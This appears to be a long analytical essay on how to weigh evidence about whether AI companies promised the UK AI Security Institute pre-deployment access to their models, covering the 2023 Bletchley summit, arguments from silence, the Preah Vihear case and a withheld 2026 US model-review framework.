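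The strongest official wording came the next day in a written statement to Parliament from the technology department. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains two versions of what the companies agreed to do. In one, they agreed to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation and testing". A company could satisfy that by hiring a private evaluator for just one generation of models. In the other, which is closer to the promise that critics later accused companies of breaking, the department wrote that Britain had welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to work with UK AISI so that their frontier models could be tested before deployment.

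This sentence identifies the tester and the timing, and calls the undertakings commitments. It doesn't identify the companies, and "work with the Institute to allow for" testing could mean negotiating about access as well as giving it. The statement deserves more weight than a press release because ministers are expected to correct errors in what they tell Parliament. The department may also have used the plural "commitments" because it had in mind private assurances to Britain that were never part of the chair's statement.

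Ministers soon shortened the claim. In a Commons debate that day, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), a minister said it was "such an achievement to agree the pre-deployment testing of models". On 13 December the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, twice told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", both times while explaining why the government had no plans for an AI bill that session.

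### Politico's report and the argument that followed

In April 2024 Politico reported that the testing was mostly not happening. Citing four people close to the matter, it wrote that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having given UK AISI access for testing. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without letting the institute test them first. Google DeepMind was the exception, according to the summary of Politico's article in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #34*.

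Two executives spoke on the record. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, said companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta's "principal relationship" was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said his company was working with the British institute on how governments might do pre-deployment testing, which he called "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

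Neither man is quoted as confirming or denying a promise. Clegg's argument fits fairly well with the chair's statement, which emphasizes the country where a model is developed, but a company trying to get out of a promise to Britain might argue the same. Clark's remark suggests that the practical terms were still unsettled, as does a February report in the Financial Times, which China Daily relayed. The Financial Times's sources said that companies which had voluntarily agreed to the tests now wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. The report is some evidence from outside the government that companies had agreed to take part, but it also means that months after the summit they didn't know what taking part involved.

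The newsletter turned Politico's report into an accusation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had "all failed to share their models with the UK AISI before deployment". For OpenAI, this was premature if Politico was right that the company had not yet released its next model.

Readers challenged the accusation in the comments on the Center for AI Safety's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One suspected a "game-of-telephone phenomenon" because he had seen no good source for the commitment, though he hadn't heard anyone at the labs deny it either. The newsletter's author replied with Sunak's speech and the press release. From these he inferred that there was probably "some kind of verbal or handshake agreement", and that the labs had violated its spirit but no specific written commitment. He also cited the companies' failure to dispute the agreement when Politico asked them about it. How much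 this supports his conclusion depends on how far a company's failure to deny a claim suggests that the claim is true.

Another commenter thought the informal agreement was only the summit's session on safety testing, which was "devoid of specific commitments". The author accepted that this was possible, and that if so the companies had not violated the agreement. In a separate thread, a sceptic looked for the "plan" in the news reports and found the chair's statement, which seemed to them to contain no commitment by the named companies to submit their models to UK AISI.

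The sceptics were right about the text, but that settled only the first of Sunak's two claims. If the companies privately agreed to deepen Britain's access, a summary of a meeting with ten other governments need not mention it, so the author's handshake theory is still possible. But the theory can't support the charge that anyone violated the agreement's spirit until someone establishes what the handshake was about, because a company could serve the purpose of testing models before release without having Britain test them.

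Forum commenters offered two conflicting pieces of hearsay. One remembered hearing from many people in AI policy, including some at UK AISI, that the companies had made such commitments. Another reported hearing privately, from people at UK AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that Politico's article was "very wrong" and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release. Both relied on unnamed sources, so readers could not check either account. Even if true, the second account concerns what the companies did, not what they had promised, so it is only a reason to be less confident in Politico's account of their conduct.

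### Rules for weighing the sources

An observer can start by ranking sources by how close each is to the undertaking. For a company's promise the order is roughly this:

1. The company's own words, in a signed text, a policy or a statement on the record. The remarks by Hassabis, Amodei, Clegg and Clark belong here, and none contains the promise.
2. A shared record that the company could have corrected. The chair's statement names the companies and came out the same day, though nobody has shown that they approved the draft.
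3. A first-hand account by a named person who took part. Sunak and Clifford are the main witnesses.
4. An official account by people relying at least partly on colleagues. This covers the press release, the written statement and probably Donelan's evidence, since according to Clifford she chaired the other session that day.
5. A news report that explains where its information came from, as Politico's did.
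6. Commentary, retellings and anonymous hearsay.

A lower-ranked source can add to a higher-ranked one, because people often agree to more than they write down. But when a lower-ranked source describes a higher-ranked one, the higher-ranked one takes precedence. Clifford's account of private talks about access is useful evidence because he knew about them and no public text covers them. His account of the chair's statement adds little, because anyone can read the statement itself.

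The ranking takes no account of motive, so the observer also has to discount claims that serve the speaker's interests. Sunak had staked a good deal on the summit and wanted a result to announce. Donelan needed a reason not to legislate. Their claims that companies had agreed to testing may be true, but both would have been tempted to make them on thin evidence. By the following April the companies had the opposite incentive, so if Meta had then denied promising Britain anything, its denial would have needed the same discount. Admissions that hurt the speaker's own case, such as Clifford's remark that the companies could walk away, deserve extra weight.

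Another rule is to trace every citation back to the original text. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and others had "signed on to the non-binding agreement". China Daily reported that companies had "signed voluntary commitments" to submit their software to the institute's tests and potentially to change it if the institute found faults. The chair's statement has no signatures and no undertaking to change anything. A Reuters story, published in the Otago Daily Times as *AI developers and govts agree on testing*, more accurately described an agreement "on the principle" that models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. All three reports cover the same summit, but they give quite different accounts of what companies agreed to do.

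Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is, so only independent confirmations should count. In May 2024, the Commons committee that had questioned Clifford and Donelan published a report on AI. Tech Monitor quotes it as finding that the summit "resulted in an agreement" about what developers would do. The committee was concerned by suggestions that UK AISI had been unable to access unreleased models. Computer Weekly reported that the committee asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee also wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access "in contravention of the agreement".

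The cross-party committee had heard about the agreement from Clifford and Donelan, both of whom spoke for the government. Unless it also had evidence from the companies, its report adds nothing to their accounts on whether the promise existed, and Sunak, Clifford, the written statement, Donelan and the committee are closer to one source than five. The Financial Times' sources are the best candidates for a second independent source, though they were anonymous and the paper's wording about signed commitments may have come from elsewhere.

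Finally, an observer should keep old versions of pages. The newsletter now opens with Sunak announcing that labs and governments had committed to work together on testing. A copy on another site, the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #34*, preserves the original opening, in which "leading AI labs committed to sharing their models before deployment" with UK AISI. The revision attributes to Sunak what the original stated as fact. Without the old copy, a reader might wonder what the commenters were objecting to, but citing that copy alone would repeat a withdrawn claim. The revised version still has the heading that AI labs failed to uphold their safety commitments.

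### Findings on each claim

The question "did the companies promise to let Britain test their models?" contains at least four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Claim | Finding | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Some agreement existed | Well supported, as an agreement on principles | The chair's statement names the companies as participants, and the Financial Times' sources had them agreeing to take part in tests |
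| It covered future models | Well supported | The chair's statement refers to "the next generation" of models, and Sunak and Clifford used similar words |
| It named UK AISI as the tester | Weakly supported | The chair's statement welcomes the institute but gives it no right to test; the written statement to UK Parliament does describe commitments to work with it |
| It required access before release | Unproven | Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it did, but the text he cited does not bear him out, and no company's own statement does either |

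The last two findings would change if someone produced a letter, an access agreement or minutes showing that a company agreed to let Britain test its models before release. The findings might also differ by company. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing access since June, so a private promise is more plausible for them than for Meta or Mistral.

A critic could fairly have written in April 2024 that the British government had claimed there was an agreement on pre-deployment testing, and that most leading companies were reportedly not giving UK AISI access. The critic could also have asked each company whether the government's claim was true. But the evidence was not strong enough to write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken a commitment to UK AISI. The government deserved some of the criticism because it had told Parliament of commitments without publishing them.

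### What later access proves about 2023

UK AISI did test models before release. A minister told Parliament in May 2024 that the institute had conducted its first such tests, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some before deployment and some after, in what Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called "voluntary collaboration" with developers. The law firm TLT (2026) wrote in August 2026 that the institute now gives the government access to frontier models before their public release.

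These tests show that the practical obstacles Clark described could be overcome. They also make it more believable that companies were willing in 2023 to work towards testing, but they don't prove that the companies had promised it. A company might have given access in 2025 because of a promise made at Bletchley, but it might equally have signed a new agreement, wanted the institute's expertise on national security risks, or hoped to avoid regulation. By then Sunak was arguing against regulation on the grounds that companies were "working really well" with the London testers. Olson (2025), who reported the remark in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, described the firms as volunteering.

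The word "voluntary" doesn't rule out an earlier promise, because promises can be voluntary. It would be stronger evidence about a promise if a minister or company had described the later tests as fulfilling what the companies agreed in 2023. Ministers do refer to pledges when they have a written text to cite. When asked about the Seoul commitments in July 2025, Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that year also centred on the published Seoul text.

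Outsiders can't compile a full record of which companies gave access. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted in a question that Google DeepMind had given the institute Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan answered that the government does not give a "running commentary" on which models are being tested. So a lack of news about a test doesn't show that a company refused one. Even if Politico's report of refusals in 2024 is right, those refusals wouldn't show that no promise existed, since a company can break a promise.

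## What a company's silence shows

The Center for AI Safety's author based part of his case against OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on the fact that they had not denied agreeing to pre-deployment testing. If they had never properly agreed to it, he wrote, he "would expect the labs to have said so" when Politico asked for comment.

Historians call it an argument from silence when someone draws a conclusion from what a source leaves out. They mostly use it to conclude that something did not happen, because a writer who would have mentioned it did not. The same method works for concluding that a company did make a promise, because the company would have denied a false report of one and did not.

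### How far silence should change an estimate

An observer needs two probabilities: the chance that the company would stay silent if it had made the commitment, and the chance that it would stay silent if it had not. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds the observer started with by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of silence if the commitment exists ÷ probability of silence if it does not)

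Suppose a company that had made the promise would stay silent nine times in ten, and otherwise would admit the promise or falsely deny it. The table shows how strong a company's silence is as evidence in three situations. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Silence if it promised | Silence if it did not | Ratio | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company never comments on anything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
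| A news story mentions the promise | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| A committee asks directly and will publish the answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

The third column matters most, and people tend to skip it. They see that a guilty company would keep quiet but easily forget to ask how often an innocent one would too.

Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018) describes a method for estimating how much silence shows, which the philosopher Timothy McGrew published in 2014. McGrew asks how likely it is that a writer would have noticed an event, that the writer would have recorded it if they noticed it, and that the record would have survived. For a company that is said to have made a promise but did not, the equivalent questions are how likely it is that the company would have known of the claim, that it would have denied the claim if it knew, and that the denial would have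 reached the public. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance of a visible denial. If they are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.85 for a passing mention in a news story, that chance is about 0.4, so the company would appear silent about 60 percent of the time. If they are 1, 0.95 and 0.95 for a committee's direct question, the chance is about 0.9.

An argument from silence can be weak even when each of its three steps is fairly likely. By Milstead's calculation, silence raises the probability of the conclusion from 0.5 to 0.79 if each step has a probability of 0.9, but to less than 0.6 if each has a probability of 0.67.

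Silence is good evidence only if the company knew of the claim, could have answered it and had a reason to. Critics sometimes forget the first condition. Secular Frontier's *Is Empathy Just Another Feeling That Can Be Suppressed if Metaphysical Naturalism* (2014) faults a blogger for arguing from his opponents' silence without ruling out that they had never heard his claim. The hardest condition to judge is usually whether the company had a reason to answer. John Lange, who wrote on the subject in 1966, doubted that anyone could find objective probabilities for one-off events like these. Milstead responds by testing whether the conclusion holds for both the highest and lowest probabilities a reasonable person could defend.

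Second-hand silence is even weaker evidence. Milstead's main example is a Victorian critic who argued that Papias, an early bishop, did not know the gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never reports Papias mentioning them. That argument depends on six probabilities, three for Papias and three for Eusebius, and if each is 0.6 it has almost no force. Similarly, the newsletter's author had seen what Politico printed, which may not have been everything the companies told Politico.

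### Innocent reasons for saying nothing

In the Bletchley case there are at least three reasons why a company that had promised nothing might not have said so.

A silent company may still have been negotiating. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a report that, three months after the summit, companies were asking what the tests were meant to achieve. A company in such talks might stay silent because announcing that it had agreed to nothing could harm the talks, and confirming the government's version could concede terms it was still contesting.

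Unreleased models are also secret. According to one private account that circulated in 2024, this was why people at the companies and UK AISI could not correct Politico's story. But a company can say whether it agreed to share its models without describing any of them, so secrecy is a poor reason not to discuss a promise, though it is a good reason not to discuss a test. It is also a weaker reason for silence once a model has been announced. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's findings on Mythos came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, even though Anthropic was withholding it from the public.

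Finally, a company that depends on a government's goodwill may stay silent to avoid contradicting the prime minister. A flat denial in November 2023 would have produced headlines about Sunak misleading the public. This reason became much weaker when he left office in July 2024, but by then fewer journalists were asking.

All three reasons make it more likely that a company that had promised nothing would stay silent. For the months after Bletchley, a probability of 0.6 seems more realistic than 0.1, so the companies' silence is only slight evidence of a promise.

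### The map of Preah Vihear

International lawyers call silence that counts as agreement "acquiescence". A leading example is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), in which Cambodia and Thailand both claimed an ancient temple in the mountains between them. In 1904 France, which then conducted Cambodia's foreign relations, agreed with Siam (now Thailand) that the frontier would follow the watershed. A joint commission was to fix the exact line, but it stopped meeting before it approved a map. Siam had asked French officers to do the mapping, and in 1908 it received eleven maps from them, one of which put the temple in Cambodia.

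The court accepted that the map bound nobody when it first appeared. But it held that the circumstances "called for some reaction" from Siam if it disagreed, for several reasons:

- Siam had asked for the maps and received fifty of the roughly 160 sets. Others went to leading geographical societies abroad.
- The map clearly marked the temple, and the frontier line ran well to the north of it.
- The people who saw the map were competent to object. They included Siam's foreign minister, its interior minister and its own members of the joint commission.
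- The interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked France for the maps and asked for fifteen more copies of each.

Thailand then passed up several chances to object. In 1930 Damrong, by then head of a royal institute, visited the temple, and a French official received him there under the French flag. Thailand did not protest. A Thai survey in 1934–35 found that the map departed from the watershed, but Thailand did not mention this when it negotiated a treaty with France in 1937. In 1947 it complained to a conciliation commission about several stretches of the frontier, but not about the temple. It did not answer four French notes about the temple in 1949 and 1950, and it first questioned the map in 1958. Thailand argued that it had held the temple all along and so had no need to object. The court was not persuaded, because the evidence of possession consisted mostly of acts by local officials.

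The judges concluded that Siam had accepted the map in 1908–09, and counted its silence as part of the evidence. They separately concluded that, even if this was doubtful, Thailand could no longer deny having accepted the map, because it had enjoyed a stable frontier for fifty years while France and Cambodia relied on that acceptance. Koo (1962), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Wellington Koo*, found that the decision's grounds could not be sustained "in fact or in law", and Roth (2023), in *The Incident of 1911*, has since reopened the factual dispute.

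Only some of what counted against Thailand applies to the companies at Bletchley. They attended the summit and almost certainly knew about the prime minister's speech. But there is no public evidence that Britain sent them its claim about access and asked them to confirm it, and the accusations came after five months, compared with fifty years in Thailand's case. The map also showed an exact line, whereas Sunak spoke of deepening "privileged access", so a company that accepted his words by staying silent did not accept any more specific commitment.

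The court thought Thailand's silence about the temple needed explaining because Thailand had objected to other parts of the frontier in 1947. That is the closest parallel to what Nick Clegg of Meta and Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico. They complained that testing was burdensome or difficult, but neither is quoted as saying that his company had never agreed to it. This is better evidence that the companies had agreed than a "no comment" would be, though Politico chose which of their remarks to print.

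### Must a company correct a false belief about its promises?

People who discussed the Politico story online disagreed about whether the companies had a duty to correct the belief that they had promised access. One commenter argued that AI developers are responsible for dispelling widely believed myths about their own commitments, and that these companies must have known that many people, including some in government, thought they had made the promise. If the companies let the belief stand and planned to say later that they had technically never promised, the commenter thought people could fairly be disappointed in them. But the commenter distinguished that disappointment from accusing the companies of breaking an explicit promise.

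Another participant asked why anyone should have to rebut things that other people keep making up. This participant accepted only that a company should not be deliberately vague to make people think it has committed itself, then back out when the time comes. The first critic conceded that companies need not answer every random rumour. They still disagreed, mainly about companies that benefit from a false belief they did nothing to start.

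It is reasonable to expect a company to correct a mistaken claim about what it agreed to, because it knows the terms, outsiders can only guess, and others may act on the mistake. Michelle Donelan cited the testing agreement when she explained to MPs why the government had no plans for an AI bill that session. But if silence counted as consent, a minister could impose a commitment on a company just by announcing one. Companies would have to monitor and contradict governments, and once they had denied some claims, people would treat every claim they hadn't denied as confirmed.

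The duty is stronger if the company helped to create the belief. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a case in which Dario Amodei reportedly gave Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, the impression that Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post allows that Anthropic might reasonably not consider itself bound, but criticises the company for failing to clarify what it had committed to.

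After Bletchley, a company could have published one sentence: "We have agreed to work with the UK institute on testing and are still discussing access." If true, this would have corrected the public's impression without exposing a model or accusing the prime minister of lying. Clark said something close to it, but only when Politico asked him five months later. Critics can fairly say the companies were not candid, but that is a less serious charge than breaking a promise.

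### When the government won't say

Governments stay silent too. On 14 January 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, declined to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release, citing "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can. A few weeks later, he refused in almost the same words when asked about xAI's Grok (Narayan, 2026, *Grok*).

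A minister would presumably give a standard reply like this whether a company had cooperated or refused, so the reply has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence either way. Collecting more of these replies doesn't help, since they all follow from the same policy.

But the government has not followed the policy consistently. In February 2026 the minister told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the institute's access to models before deployment was "unparalleled globally" (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In May Narayan told the Commons that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, and he named Mythos. In July, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), he told Parliament that the institute gets pre-deployment access to recent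 core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

By July, the minister had largely answered January's question for OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for xAI or Meta. Their absence from his list is some evidence that they had not given the same access, because a minister defending voluntary testing would have liked a longer list. The evidence isn't strong, because he may not have counted their models as "core frontier" ones, or the companies may have asked for secrecy. His remark in May about engaging with "all the frontier companies" doesn't settle the matter, since engagement could mean only a meeting.

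Leaving an assumption in a question uncorrected is even weaker evidence. During the exchange in May, the MP Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's pre-release analysis of models had not prevented Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. A listener could take this to mean the institute had tested Grok before release. The minister replied about the law on such images and didn't say whether it had. But Dodds had asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach, so he had little reason to discuss which models the institute had tested.

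### Silence about promising and silence about performing

A company may decline to say whether it made a promise or whether it kept one. Observers should assess these two silences separately because companies have different reasons for each.

Giving a government access to a model is good publicity, and companies can announce it themselves. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had published posts about giving American and British government researchers access to their models. If a company won't say, well after a launch, whether it gave access before release, that is moderate evidence that it did not. For example, Google DeepMind did not answer a press question about sharing Gemini 2.5 Pro with governments, and later confirmed that UK AISI had not had the model before release, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*.

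A company that fails to give access breaks a promise only if it made one, so a critic who infers both the promise and the failure from silence has to multiply the probabilities. Suppose the company's silence about whether it promised access makes it 60 percent likely that it did, and its silence about whether it gave access makes it 60 percent likely that it didn't. If the two are independent, the chance that the company broke a promise is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because companies that promise access are more likely to give it.

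A journalist can get better evidence by asking the company two questions in writing: "Did you agree to give UK AISI access to your models before release?" and "Did UK AISI have access to this model before release?" The journalist should quote the official claim, set a deadline and publish the full reply. If the company answers the second question but ignores the first, it can hardly say that it missed the question or had a policy of not commenting.

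## Agreements whose text is withheld

Some agreements are known to exist, but the parties withhold the text. Outsiders have to work out the terms from the law behind the agreement, leaks, the companies' statements and the parties' actions. The main current example is the US government's framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The Trump administration finished it in August 2026 and briefed selected companies on it, but decided not to publish it.

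### What the executive order settles

The framework carries out a public order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register. President Trump signed it as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In section 3, he gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a decision the order leaves to the NSA's director.

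The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework, together with AI developers, through which developers "would be able to":

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

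The order contains no promise by any company. Trump was instructing his own agencies, and the phrase "would be able to" gives developers an option. Showing that a developer committed to a review requires other evidence.

Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. Press accounts often misdescribe this period. For example, Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that companies have up to 30 days to submit models before their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, keeps the order's wording.

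The clause on licensing is also narrow, because it covers only section 3. It reads "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as their authority for a licensing system, but the clause doesn't stop them from holding a model back under some other law. A later section adds that nobody can use the order to enforce rights against the government, so a developer couldn't sue under the order if officials kept its model for 40 days.

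The order doesn't define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, so commentators have supplied their own definitions. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses nearly the same definition that companies accepted at Seoul in 2024. But the order's threshold depends on cyber capabilities, so a model could meet the Seoul definition without being a covered model.

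### Completion, secrecy and the demands for publication

On 3 August a White House official said the administration's AI framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. The administration wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials met companies to go over it, and three people familiar with the discussions said there were no plans to release it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Officials also told the companies that they would hold a public event that month to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

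The framework is unclassified but unpublished, though much of the commentary treats it as classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) drew this distinction on the day of the announcement. Other parts of the scheme are classified. The order makes the benchmarking process classified, and Axios reported that the threshold is too. A White House official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order did not require publication, so withholding the text broke no promise made there.

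The administration has given little other explanation. It declined to comment to Axios and didn't answer Semafor, and Forlini couldn't determine whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid outside input. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, since a developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worry American agencies most. But these risks don't explain why the definition of a covered model, or the rules for officials who handle one, were also withheld. An article in Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether the review applied to them.

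Demands for publication began at once. In a letter dated 3 August and released by Senator Warner's office (2026), five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration about its limits on access to advanced models and wrote that "a clear public framework is necessary". On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to release the framework. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), they accepted that some portions might legitimately be withheld. They argued that a text shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

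In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the framework, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No published text is known as of early December, but the last firm confirmation that it was still secret dates from 13 October.

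### Who has read it, and whether they agreed to it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the most likely to know the text well, because all three commented on a draft before the deadline. A White House official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia reportedly attended the 4 August briefing, but they may not have received a copy of the text.

The reports conflict on whether smaller firms took part. Forlini's sources said that "a variety of smaller companies" attended. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's report that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from such conversations. Both could be true if a few small firms were invited and most were not.

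Whether the companies accepted the framework is more important and even less clear. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, wrote that those at the meeting "agreed to the proposed arrangement", but she named no source and quoted no company confirming it. Two days earlier, in the same magazine, Forlini had described participants as companies that "may choose to participate". Nolan may have meant that each company would submit its next covered model, or only that nobody objected to the plan. Until a company confirms that it has opted in, its participation is an unverified pledge.

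### What leaked

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), whose sources had heard about the meetings. A source familiar with the briefing confirmed part of the account to Nolan. Two other reports appeared the next day: Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026).

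| Reported term | Reported by | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models are closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk | Axios; Nolan | What counts as "state-of-the-art" or a "national security risk" |
| Open models are exempt | Axios; Mitchell; Dahlkamp and colleagues | How long the exemption will last, as officials are considering ending it |
| Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review | Axios | Who decides if they disagree |
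| Models stay in high-security environments, with detailed access logs | Axios | Who runs the environments and who can inspect the logs |
| Companies should submit models close to their release version | Axios | Whether this is a condition or advice |

The exemption for open models, whose weights anyone can download, has the best support, but the three outlets may have relied on people who attended the same meeting. Their agreement is good evidence of what officials told the companies, but weaker evidence of the document's wording. The reported definition also doesn't quite match the order, which bases coverage on a threshold of cyber capability. The framework may have added conditions, or someone may have summarised loosely.

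Axios wrote that during the 30-day review, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff would have limited use of their model while the government examined it. That would be a serious restriction, because developers use unreleased models for their own research, and safety researchers have long worried about such use.

But the employees could also be the government's. The order requires safeguards against "insider risk" when a developer hands over a model, and limiting which officials can open it would be an obvious one. The storage rules and access logs fit that reading. A company that joined would be agreeing to restrict its own research for up to a month if Nolan's reading is right, but receiving protection against theft if the employees are the government's. A reader with the document could probably tell quickly which reading is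 correct.

### Reading a licensing system into what happened in June

Critics have inferred more from the government's conduct than from the leaks. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. It gradually restored access after negotiating with the administration.

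Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day.

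The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited preview, argued that the order had really set up an involuntary preapproval system and that events had proved it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor in August that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress conceded that no single step had created a licensing system but argued that the steps together amounted to one. The Brennan Center (2026) wrote more cautiously in June that the ban on foreign users may have been a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

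The administration's denial is in the order's clause about licensing. A legal argument also supports it. An article in Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without either citing an existing statute, which the order doesn't do, or getting a new one from Congress. If that is right, officials had a good reason to keep a formal licence out of the framework.

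The critics and the administration are partly answering different questions: whether the unpublished framework requires developers to obtain approval, and whether the government can stop a release in practice, whatever the framework contains. Observers can weigh conduct as they would silence, by asking how likely the conduct would be under each explanation.

The June events are only weak evidence about the text. They took place before the framework was finished, and the export controls used a separate legal power. The Commerce Department could have acted as it did whether officials were drafting a compulsory or an optional scheme. The events do show what the government wanted that month, and Forlini thought the August talks were probably meant to formalise its recent dealings with companies. Both points make a stricter text somewhat more likely, but they fall well short of showing that the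 text requires approval.

The Anthropic and OpenAI cases are better evidence about practice. Anthropic had to take two products off the market within hours, and OpenAI changed its launch plans when the government asked. Any developer deciding whether to refuse a later request would remember both. But the Anthropic case is easy to exaggerate. The order as reported applied only to foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut out everyone else because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. FAI nonetheless wrote that the administration "revoked public access" to Fable. The Center for American Progress itself allowed that the controls may have been legitimate.

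Small differences in wording also matter in OpenAI's case. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the preview's users as "vetted by the federal government", but OpenAI had said only that it had shared their participation with the government. That could mean officials approved the list or just received it. The phrase "green light" suggests formal approval, but it came from the reporters. OpenAI's own account is firm evidence that the government made a request and the company complied, but it doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

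The limited preview seems to go further than the order. Section 3 describes government access before a model reaches trusted partners, but provides for no further wait before the public release. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 for nearly two weeks before everyone else. Either the unpublished framework now provides for such a delay, and so goes beyond the order, or the government was asking for something outside it.

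A refusal would best show whether taking part is voluntary. If a developer declined a review, released a covered model and wasn't penalized, that would be strong evidence that it is. A penalty that officials tied to the refusal would support the critics. Continued cooperation can't settle the question, because companies also have reasons to cooperate when they don't have to. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions, who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

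### The CAISI testing agreements

The older testing agreements with CAISI raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service quotes one term, under which NIST would "receive access to major new models" from each company before and after public release.

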